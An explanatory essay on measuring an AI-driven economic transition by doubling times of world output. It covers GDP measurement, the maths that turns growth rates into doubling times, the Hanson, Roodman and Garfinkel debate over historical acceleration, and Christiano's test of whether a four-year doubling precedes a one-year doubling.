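# Doubling times of economic output as a measure of an AI-driven transition

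## What a doubling time says about an economy

An economy's doubling time is the number of years it takes to double its output. For the world as a whole, that is currently a little over twenty years. Economists usually report growth as a percentage per year, which can be converted to a doubling time. Growth of 3% a year doubles output in about 23 years, and growth of 30% a year doubles it in less than three. Writers on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, often use doubling times to describe how fast such a change might come. A recurring question in their debates, posed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles within one year.

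### What counts as output

Output here nearly always means gross domestic product (GDP). *Measuring GDP*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund, defines GDP as the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. "Final" means that the buyer is the last user. Businesses also sell to each other, so adding up every sale would count the same things repeatedly.

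In a textbook example from Macmillan's *Calculating GDP*, a mining company sells $4,200 of iron ore to a steelmaker, the steelmaker sells $9,000 of steel to a car manufacturer, and the manufacturer sells a car for $21,500. Sales total $34,700, but the final output is one car worth $21,500, since the price of the car includes the steel and the price of the steel includes the ore. Statisticians can count only the car, or add up each producer's value added, which is its sales minus what it paid other businesses for inputs. Both methods give the same total.

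| Producer | Sales | Inputs bought | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining company | $4,200 | $0 | $4,200 |
| Steelmaker | $9,000 | $4,200 | $4,800 |
| Car manufacturer | $21,500 | $9,000 | $12,500 |
| Total | $34,700 | $13,200 | $21,500 |

Value added is also what a business has left to pay out. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) counts it as employees' pay, plus taxes on production less subsidies, plus the operating surplus that remains with the business. So GDP is both the value of what an economy makes for final users and the income that people and firms earn from making it. A company contributes its value added to GDP, not its whole revenue. If an AI company rents computers from a cloud provider and sells subscriptions to law firms, its value added excludes the rent, and the final buyers are the law firms' clients.

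GDP leaves out most unpaid production. In the IMF primer's example, a baker adds to GDP by selling a loaf to a customer, but baking the same loaf for the family adds only the cost of the ingredients. "Gross" means before subtracting wear and tear on machines and buildings.

GDP in current prices is an awkward measure of growth because prices change. If every price doubles and production stays the same, GDP in current prices doubles, but nobody has anything more. To calculate real GDP, statisticians use a price index, a weighted average of price changes, to remove the part of the increase that comes from prices alone. The choice of weights can matter a great deal when some prices fall steeply, but even in ordinary years the correction is large. According to figures in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the dollar value of world output rose by about 34% between 2019 and 2025, while real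 output, with countries weighted at market exchange rates, rose by about 16%. Inflation and currency movements account for the difference. Using dollar values instead of real output for those years would therefore cut the world economy's estimated doubling time from 28 years to 14.

Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP, converted to a common currency. The conversion can use market exchange rates, at which people trade currencies, or purchasing power parity (PPP) rates, which equalise what money buys. PPP rates give more weight to poorer countries, where services are cheap. The IMF's example is a haircut, which costs more in New York than in Bishkek. World output in 2025 was about $118 trillion at market rates and $210 trillion at PPP rates. The choice also affects measured growth, because many of the countries that gain weight under PPP are growing quickly. In its April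 2026 figures, the IMF put world growth in 2025 at 3.4% with PPP weights and 2.9% with market weights.

### From a growth rate to a doubling time

Suppose an economy starts with output Y and grows by a fraction r every year. After one year its output is Y × (1 + r), and after t years it is Y × (1 + r)^t. Output has doubled at the time T for which

(1 + r)^T = 2.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives T × ln(1 + r) = ln 2, and so

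T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

The starting level Y has dropped out. A village and a continent that grow at the same rate double in the same time.

Many growth models treat growth as continuous, like interest that compounds at every instant instead of once a year. Output at time t is then Y × e^(gt), where g is the continuous growth rate, and the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.693 / g.

This is the source of the rule of thumb that divides 70 by the percentage growth rate. The formulas for annual and continuous growth give the same doubling time for any economy, because an economy that grows by r over a year has a continuous rate of g = ln(1 + r), which is slightly smaller than r. Confusion arises only when someone quotes a percentage without saying which rate it is.

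| Quoted growth rate | Doubling time if the rate is annual | Doubling time if the rate is continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 years | 34.7 years |
| 3% | 23.4 years | 23.1 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 6.9 years |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.6 years |
| 18.9% | 4.0 years | 3.7 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 100% | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |

A growth rate can be annual or continuous, and the two imply different doubling times. At 2% the difference is negligible, about four months in 35 years, but it matters more at higher rates. A forecast of 15.4% growth implies a doubling in 4.8 years if the rate is annual and 4.5 years if it is continuous. At 100%, the doubling time is almost a third shorter if the rate is continuous. Official statistics use annual rates, while theoretical models often use continuous ones, so a comparison between a model's output and a four-year threshold has to account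 for the difference.

The latest official figures, which the IMF released in October 2026, put world economic growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, as ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 20 and 23 years. A single year is a noisy guide, though. Compounding the IMF's PPP-weighted growth rates from 2008 to 2025 shows output rising by about three quarters in 18 years, including the slump of 2020. That implies a doubling time of about 22 years. At market exchange rates, the doubling time for 2025 would be 24 years. Part of this growth comes from a rising population. Output per person has been growing at a little over 2% a year and doubles about every thirty years.

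### Levels, rates and changes in the rate

The level of output is how much an economy produces in a year, and the growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises from one year to the next. Growth accelerates when the growth rate itself rises, which shortens the doubling time. An economy growing at a steady 3% doubles its output about every 23 years, so its growth is not accelerating. A plot of its output still curves upward, because the economy adds more goods each year than it did the year before, and people sometimes mistake that curve for acceleration.

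When an economy's growth rate is changing, its doubling time can mean either how long output would take to double at the current rate or how long output actually took to double. If an economy grows by 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in successive years, the first year's rate implies a doubling time of about 14 years and the fourth year's implies about 2 years, but output actually doubles in just over four years.

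A doubling time calculated from the current growth rate can be too short if growth later slows. Suppose an economy is growing at 3% a year when a new technology lifts output 20% above its old path over five years, after which growth returns to 3%. During those five years the economy grows at 6.8% a year, which implies a doubling time of about ten years. But output takes 17 years to double from the start of the burst, because the technology raised the level of output and changed the growth rate only for a while.

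Growth rates are also hard to judge intuitively, because small-sounding differences compound. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) advise first asking how much richer we will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Being twice as rich in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year. Being ten times as rich requires 16.6%, and another 15 years at that pace would make us a hundred times as rich as today. They add that growth will not jump overnight from its present rate of around 2%, so the later years would have to make up for the slow early ones. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, reaching ten times today's output by year 15 requires almost 25% a year over the remaining ten.

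The exercise is a useful check on the predictions that Moll and Imas collect from people close to the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100% a year. These rates are all very fast, but they lead to quite different economies. Over 15 years, 10% growth multiplies output by about 4, 15% by about 8, 30% by about 51, and yearly doubling by nearly 33,000. Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

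Doubling times are appealing partly because they directly describe changes in the level of output. An economy that becomes twice as rich in 15 years has a 15-year doubling time. One that becomes ten times as rich over the same period doubles a little over three times, or about once every four and a half years.

### Why writers on AI count in doublings

People who expect AI to transform the economy tend to compare it with the largest changes in the past, and doubling times make growth rates across that span easier to grasp. Historical reconstructions, which are very rough, put world growth in the millennia around the start of farming at a few thousandths of a percent a year. An economy growing at 0.003% a year takes 23,000 years to double, compared with 23 years at 3%. Doubling times can also be compared directly with the time people would have to respond, since we think in years about how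 long it takes to pass a law, build a power station or train a new generation of specialists.

Doubling times also make it easier to compare the thresholds that different authors use. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines "explosive growth" as more than 30% annual growth of GWP, which is a doubling time of 2.6 years or less. Thirty percent is about ten times the average growth rate of the world economy since 1900, which Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) puts at about 3% a year. The threshold falls between a four-year doubling, which needs an average of 18.9% a year, and a one-year doubling, which needs 100%. An economy could therefore complete a four-year doubling without a single year of explosive growth in Davidson's sense.

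Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable to do so. The definition concerns what the software could do, so transformative AI might exist for some time while measured growth stayed ordinary, if laws or habits kept people from using it.

Converting "ten times faster" into a doubling time requires a starting growth rate. If growth starts at 3% a year, ten times faster means 30%, and the doubling time falls from 23.4 years to 2.6. Starting from the 3.5% of 2025, it means 35% and a doubling time of 2.3 years. A tenfold rise in the annual rate cuts the doubling time by somewhat less than a factor of ten, while a tenfold rise in the continuously compounded rate cuts it by exactly ten. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about whether growth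 will accelerate like this at all.

A more practical weakness of an annual growth threshold is that an economy can pass it by recovering from a disaster. Macao's output fell by 54% in 2020, and the IMF records growth of 75% for 2023, yet Macao still produced about a fifth less that year than in 2019. To exclude such cases, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require real GWP in a year to exceed 130% of its maximum over all previous years, so only the part of a rebound above the old peak counts. They also specify output as statistical agencies would measure it, under conditions at least as good as those in today's richest economies.

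Both definitions refer to the whole world, which matters because single countries have already grown explosively. Guyana began pumping offshore oil at the end of 2019, and by IMF figures its economy was about six and a half times as large in 2025 as in 2019, a doubling every 2.2 years. Growth exceeded 30% in four of those six years. But Guyana could buy its drilling equipment and sell its oil abroad, which the world economy as a whole cannot do.

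## Past doublings: separate growth eras or one long acceleration

The world economy used to double far more slowly than it does now. Christiano once worked out how long each doubling of world output had taken since the year 1, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong:

| Doubling completed in | Years it took (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
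| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The first few rows are very uncertain. In *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, DeLong (2026) still calls long-run figures of this kind "my guesses". Even so, doubling times clearly fell from centuries to 15 years, then stopped falling in the 1970s.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides economic history into a few eras, each with a roughly constant doubling time, separated by transitions to much faster growth. Christiano sees a single acceleration throughout history, with interruptions. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives this second view its most careful statistical treatment. If history consists of separate eras, growth could stay near its present rate for a long time and then speed up a hundredfold. If it is one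 long acceleration, each doubling should tend to take somewhat less time than the one before.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output from 2 million BC to 2000 AD. Most come from DeLong. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted newer population figures of about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Hanson revised the paper several times, and the numbers below come mainly from the 3 May 2000 version.

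The simplest form of the idea adds up several exponential terms, each growing at its own constant rate from the beginning. Faster terms start out much smaller, so a slow term makes up nearly all output until a faster one catches up. After that, the whole economy grows at the faster rate. Hanson needed four terms to match the data, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Three correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year term has no obvious counterpart in history, and seems to be there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a sum of three terms allows.

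Hanson therefore replaced the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which economists use to describe how easily one thing can take the place of another. If x is the output of the old mode of growth and y is the output of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When the power a is 1, this is the simple sum. Other values make the switch from the old growth rate to the new one more or less abrupt. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is

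w = y^a / (x^a + y^a).

Hanson estimates a, which determines how abruptly a new growth mode takes over, at 2.4 for the transition from hunting to farming. At that value, a new mode one-tenth the size of the old one gets a weight of 0.4%, and one ten times the size gets 99.6%, so growth shifts almost entirely to the new mode as it overtakes the old one. For the transition from farming to industry, the estimate is 0.094, which gives weights of 45% and 55% and a much slower change. Hanson's interpretation is that farming replaced hunting abruptly because both needed the same land and labour. He sees farming and industry as helping each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

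| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output it added | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 AD | more than 9.2 | about 145 times |

The speed-up for hunting is relative to the growth of animal brains. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and Hanson treats this as the growth mode before human economies. The world economy has never reached the 6.3-year doubling time for industry. In the fitted model, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode only in 2020, and growth in 2000 was still a blend of the two, with a doubling time of roughly 15 years.

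To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will resemble one of the three in the table. Applying those speed-ups to a 6.3-year doubling time gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. In one illustration, a mode with a 2.3-week doubling time begins to affect growth noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BC and 2040. Hanson calls such results fantastic, but notes that accurate forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

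The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is misleadingly narrow because it depends on choosing the CES function over the simple sum. The same method applied to the four-term sum gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The two models fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. When Hanson refitted both using only data up to 1900, the sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in the data, while the CES model predicted 22-fold. So even someone who accepts the whole framework has little reason to prefer a doubling time of 1.3 weeks to one of four years.

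The forecast also changed between versions. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an early announcement of the results, gave a range of one month to four years. Hanson released a substantially newer version of the paper in October 2000. Roodman, citing a revision from that December, reports a next doubling time measured in days. In the abstract of another version, Hanson also puts it in days, but writes that the record only "weakly suggests" such a mode. The May figures, between 9 and 16 days, are compatible with a doubling time measured in days.

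### Hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same however large the economy becomes. In hyperbolic growth, it rises with output. The usual equation is

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B),

where y is output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s × y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate.

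To solve the equation for B above 0, collect the terms in y on one side:

y^−(1+B) dy = s dt.

Integrating from an initial output y₀ at time 0 gives

(y₀^−B − y^−B) / B = s × t,

which rearranges to

y = (y₀^−B − s × B × t)^(−1/B).

The bracket shrinks steadily as time passes. Because the power outside it is negative, output becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at

t = y₀^−B / (s × B) = 1 / (B × g₀),

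where g₀ is the initial growth rate, s × y₀^B. An economy with B = 0.5 that is growing at 1% a year would therefore reach infinite output in 200 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis of DeLong's series, arrives at about the same figure for an economy growing at that rate.

Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^−B times as long as the one before. If B is 1, each takes half as long, so a 20-year doubling is followed by doublings of 10, 5 and 2.5 years, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 years. If B is 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the last, and the whole series, starting from the same 20-year doubling, takes about 63 years.

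Christiano's illustration of a possible future looks much like the case where B is 1. Successive doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, and then half a year, so output doubles over about five years before it first doubles in one year. Christiano dated the end of the 20-year doubling to 2025 and the end of the one-year doubling to 2043, but had little idea whether the sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

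The most famous hyperbolic forecast was of population rather than economic output. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted the equation to 2,000 years of estimates of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A post by Open Philanthropy points out that the choice of a Friday the thirteenth was evidently tongue in cheek. The three researchers reasoned that the size of a population should affect how fast it grows, because people compete for resources and copy each other's inventions. If two populations grew separately at the same rate, adding them together would produce no extra growth.

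World population has not followed the curve. Von Foerster and colleagues published it just before birth rates began to fall across the world. According to figures in Roodman, the average number of births per woman halved from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. The curve had appeared to fit two thousand years of population history, but it did not predict this decline.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

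Von Foerster's equation produces a single path. Real history has epidemics, wars and lucky inventions, and their effects compound, because a setback leaves a smaller economy that then grows more slowly. Roodman adds these shocks to the equation, along with a steady rate of gain or loss:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

Here dW is a random push at each instant, σ sets the size of the pushes, and δ is the steady gain or loss, such as the loss of old knowledge. The model gives a probability distribution for output at every date instead of one predicted value, so Roodman can check how surprising each historical observation is.

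Roodman's preferred data consist of 35 observations between 10,000 BCE and 2019. They yield an estimate of 0.55 for B, with a standard error of 0.05. Since the estimate is eleven standard errors above zero, the model firmly rejects a single constant growth rate for the whole period. Starting from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Other choices of data shift the date by between 6 and 26 years:

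| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman starts at 10,000 BCE because the emergence of language, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, may have changed how growth works. He uses one observation per decade after 1950, which reduces the influence of booms and recessions.

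Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. The equation treats investment and invention as if they took effect instantly, which may be tolerable at 1% growth a year but not at 1% an hour. It also ignores how people would change their saving and spending, and the limits of energy and natural resources. In one simulation where economic activity uses up natural resources, output climbs steeply and then collapses to zero. Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and thinks it could move sharply in either direction.

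Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that some input, such as technology or the labour force, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. When Roodman lets every input depend on output, the model economies almost always accelerate or decline. On this view, the earlier acceleration is expected, and the two centuries of steady growth in income per person in the richest countries need explaining.

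As Roodman notes, Hanson's series of ever faster growth modes would also end in a singularity if it continued. After a mode that doubles output every two weeks, another 150-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to a little over two hours. But Hanson expects growth to hit physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

### How much the ancient data can support

Researchers estimate world output for dates such as 5000 BCE by multiplying a rough figure for population by a rough figure for output per person. For most of history people lived near subsistence, so population accounts for nearly all of the growth in estimated output. In Roodman's series, output rises 49-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, while population rises 42-fold.

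The figures for output per person are partly assumptions. DeLong noticed that between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, population grew faster when output per person was higher. DeLong used this relationship to infer output per person from population growth as far back as a million years ago. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from a time when people were escaping the limits of subsistence, so it may not hold for the long period when those limits applied. Roodman instead assumes $400 a year, in 1990 prices, for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and fills the gaps between later estimates by assuming that output per person rose along with population.

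The population figures are no more reliable. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the sources behind a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which is the best-known case for hyperbolic growth. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book, which is also Roodman's source for the period. Roodman found that one of the newer figures in Hanson's paper, an estimate of half a million people before 500,000 BC, appears to contain an arithmetic error, since its stated assumptions give 9.65 million.

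The apparent acceleration in growth before 1500 depends heavily on the estimate for 1 CE. In Roodman's series, world output was $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, $78 billion in 1 CE and $274 billion in 1500, so it doubled about every 1,800 years before 1 CE and every 830 years afterwards. However, Roodman uses an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% for population in 1 CE. If population, and therefore output, was 75% higher that year, the doubling time was about 1,560 years before 1 CE and 1,500 years afterwards, and the acceleration nearly disappears.

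Garfinkel concluded that there is very little evidence of hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution, and that a one-off transition fits the record at least as well. He also examined archaeological evidence, including population estimates from radiocarbon dates, and found the better-grounded datasets weakly inconsistent with a hyperbolic trend. Christiano replied that those estimates are hard to trust, because changes in how people live also affect how much datable material they leave behind.

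Roodman's paper tests how errors in the ancient data would affect its results. Lowering all the early output figures, with the largest cuts to the oldest, reduces B to 0.49 and moves the median date to 2050. Raising them similarly increases B to 0.62 and moves the date to 2043. These changes are modest, but the test shifts all the early figures in the same direction. It does not cover errors where the figure for one date is too low and its neighbours are about right, which can create or erase an acceleration.

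Roodman has also objected that Garfinkel concentrated on the case where B is 1, when any value above 0 eventually leads to infinite output. That is correct, but the data from before industrialisation cannot show whether B was above 0. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population estimates up to 1700, the plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, which means exponential growth, and ends just below Roodman's estimate.

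In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano accepts that the figures for 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show much. He argues that we should therefore fall back on whichever model seemed more plausible beforehand, and that a single acceleration is simpler than a series of jumps. The better data after 1500 also show growth rising over several centuries, which three plain exponentials fit badly. But Garfinkel's alternative allows for that too, since a one-off transition could have taken a few centuries. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair. The acceleration around the industrial revolution is well established, but it is unclear whether it continued an older trend.

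### The slowdown since the 1960s

The recent data are much better, and they do not fit the hyperbola. In Roodman's series, world output grew by 5.0% a year in the 1960s and by 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019. The economy grew about sixfold between the midpoints of those periods. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level, but it fell by more than a quarter.

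Slate Star Codex's *1960* argues that doubling times followed a nearly straight line on a graph until 1960, and that even an ancient Egyptian economist could have used it to predict infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. The line was less straight than that, as AI Impacts found when it extrapolated from DeLong's series. Growth from 0 to 500 CE gave a date for infinite growth between 1700 and 2000, while growth from 500 to 1000 CE gave about 2100.

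The slowdown also weakens the case for the 2047 date. At the level of output in 2019, Roodman's fitted parameters imply expected growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth was about 3%, so the projection requires growth to more than double immediately. If we start from the actual growth rate and keep B at 0.55, the formula 1 / (B × g₀) puts infinite output in the early 2080s. Without shocks, Roodman's parameters would have raised output by about 60% between 2019 and 2025. It actually rose by about 16% at market exchange rates. Six slow years don't refute the model, which allows for large shocks, but they continue a pattern Roodman had already found, in which output since 1960 has landed lower and lower in the model's predicted range.

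The predicted date also moves later as new data arrive. When Roodman stops the series in 2000, the median date is 2031, but with data up to 2019 it is 2047. Using DeLong's data up to 2000 gives 2022, which has already passed, and a simple hyperbola that Hanson fitted for comparison reached infinity in 2004.

Hanson's CES model does badly on recent growth too. In 2020, when the model gives the farming and industrial modes equal weight, it implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years, or growth of 5.7% a year. The world economy has actually been doubling about every 22 years. Part of the gap with official statistics comes from DeLong's preferred data, which add a quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better goods. Spread evenly, this adds only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

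Christiano knew about the slowdown when making the list of doublings, and still thought acceleration would probably resume at some point. The slowdown has lasted forty years, which is a long time, but assuming it will continue indefinitely also means extrapolating from one part of the record. The slowdown does make it hard to predict when acceleration might resume.

### Few transitions and no stated cause

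Recent growth has been slower than both models predict, but the prediction errors of Roodman's model over a longer period lend some support to the idea of eras. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher within the predicted range, before the long decline after 1960. If the errors were random, high and low results should be mixed. Roodman tested for this and rejected it, which suggests that growth comes in episodes that a smooth acceleration with random shocks does not capture.

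A model with separate eras can match such episodes more closely, partly because it has more adjustable parameters. Hanson's four-term sum has eight, a starting level and a growth rate for each term, and the CES version also has eight. Roodman's model has four. Hanson's models have average errors of under 2%, compared with 10% for the simple hyperbola, but extra parameters would improve the fit even if the eras were not real.

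The larger difficulty for Hanson's forecast is that human history contains only two transitions between modes, to farming and to industry. The third comparison uses the growth of animal brains, which is not a measure of output. Two or three cases are very weak evidence of whether there will be another speed-up or how large it would be, and even weaker evidence of when it would come. When Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would add as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming mode had, the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings differently moved it to 2067 or 2075. Studying regions separately might have provided more cases, but Roodman found the early data for the Americas and Africa too thin to analyse on their own.

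Neither curve explains why growth sped up. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, and may grow unnoticed inside the old economy until then. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. Hanson takes this as weak evidence that organised science drove the industrial mode. If so, the next mode might already be visible as a small activity growing much faster than everything else, but most fast-growing activities slow down long before they transform the economy.

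The usual explanation for the hyperbola is a loop in which more people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. The loop would also help explain the slowdown, because once richer families began having fewer children, extra output no longer led to extra people. Growth could accelerate again if something else replaced population in the loop, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible candidate. Whether AI could fill that role depends on how production and research work, which cannot be learned from a curve fitted to past output.

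## A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano set out the test in a 2018 essay about takeoff, the passage from AI with limited influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. He predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same for other pairs of intervals in a four-to-one ratio, such as a doubling over eight years before the first doubling over two. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if it meets this condition and fast if it doesn't.

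The test was meant to distinguish a future in which growth rises from 3% a year to very high rates by way of something like 30% from one in which it jumps directly from 3% to 3,000%. At 3,000%, output grows 31-fold in a year and doubles about every ten and a half weeks. Christiano expected AI that could produce 50% growth to arrive years before AI that could produce 100%. He chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

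Whether takeoff is slow or fast affects how people should prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that in a slow takeoff, everyone can see that something enormous is happening before the most dangerous systems exist. Researchers can test weaker systems first, and governments have time to get involved. In a fast takeoff, safety methods have to be ready beforehand, without practice on weaker systems.

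### Why "slow" means more change earlier

Suppose that in two possible worlds output begins its first one-year doubling in 2040. In one, the economy grows 3% a year until then, so it expands by 13% between 2036 and 2040. In the other, output doubles over those four years. The second world has the slow takeoff, but if the two economies were the same size in 2036, the second world's is almost 80% larger by 2040.

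Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and became Christiano's main opponent on this question, objected that this is true only relative to the date when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes achievable. Many people who expect a slow takeoff also expect that date to be later. The example above sets the date at 2040, but the criterion doesn't specify one.

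The term "slow takeoff" has caused confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" in place of "slow" and "fast", because people will predictably take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is far away.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had also used the same words differently, in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) summarises his definitions as a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days. These definitions depend on how long the takeoff lasts, while Christiano's depends on the order of two doublings. A takeoff in which output doubles over four years and then over one year would be slow for Christiano but probably moderate for Bostrom.

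### When the four-year doubling has to finish

"Before" could mean that the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling finishes or before it starts, but only the second reading gives a useful test.

To see why, suppose the first one-year doubling runs from time T to T + 1. Output at T + 1 is then twice what it was at T. If the economy grew at all in the three years before T, output more than doubled over the four years from T − 3 to T + 1. If growth is continuous, output exactly doubled over some four-year interval ending slightly before T + 1.

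On this reading, even an extremely abrupt takeoff would pass. Suppose an economy grows at 3% a year until, one day, it doubles within 24 hours. It had already grown by about 13% over the previous four years, so it completes a four-year doubling about 20 hours into that day. It had grown by only 3% over the previous year, so it completes a one-year doubling about three hours later, at 23 hours.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question called *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022). Under a literal reading, the answer is yes if growth is continuous and a two-year doubling ever happens. Forecasters gave yes a 61% chance in September 2025. Some may have been allowing for the possibility that neither doubling happens by 2049, when the question is due to resolve. Others probably had in mind a stricter test, in which the slower doubling must finish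 before the faster one starts. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, states this test for a four-year doubling and the first one-year doubling.

On the strict reading, the four-year interval has to end by time T. If growth has only been speeding up, the best candidate is the last four years before T, so the economy passes if

Y(T) ≥ 2 × Y(T − 4),

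where Y is output.

This condition depends on how much the economy grows before the first one-year doubling, which is somewhat different from the contrast between 30% and 3,000% growth that motivated it. An economy that grows at 20% a year for five years and then leaps to 3,000% meets the condition, although its growth rate never stayed near 30%. (Four years at 20% would not be enough, because the first one-year doubling begins about ten months before the leap and includes those months of slower growth.) An economy can also accelerate smoothly through every growth rate and still fail the condition if it spends too little time at the intermediate rates. This is one reason "smooth" and "sharp" are imperfect replacements for "slow" and "fast".

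### The condition for hyperbolic growth

Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes 2^−B times as long as the one before, where B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. The doubling just before a one-year doubling therefore takes 2^B years. If that is four years or less, output at least doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling starts. If it is more than four, output does not double in those four years, and no earlier four-year interval can do better, because growth was slower then. The economy passes exactly when

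2^B ≤ 4, which means B ≤ 2.

For a four-year doubling to come before a one-year doubling on a pure hyperbola, each doubling must take at least a quarter as long as the one before. The same condition determines whether an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one, so every version of Christiano's test gives the same answer.

We can also work out how much output grows in the last four years. Let τ be the time left until the curve reaches infinity. Output is proportional to τ^(−1/B), so it doubles when τ shrinks to 2^−B times its starting value. A doubling therefore lasts τ × (1 − 2^−B), and a one-year doubling starts when

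τ = 1 / (1 − 2^−B).

Four years earlier, the time left was τ + 4. The ratio of output at the two dates is

((τ + 4) / τ)^(1/B) = (1 + 4 × (1 − 2^−B))^(1/B).

| B | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Gap between the first four-year doubling and the first one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 68% | 4.4-fold | 5.5 years |
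| 1 | 50% | 3-fold | 2 years |
| 2 | 25% | 2-fold | none |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.65-fold | fails the test |

With B at 0.55, Roodman's estimate from historical output, the economy completes a four-year doubling well before its first one-year doubling begins. Successive doublings take 4, 2.7, 1.9, 1.3 and 0.9 years. Annual growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling is 31%, 38%, 48% and 65%.

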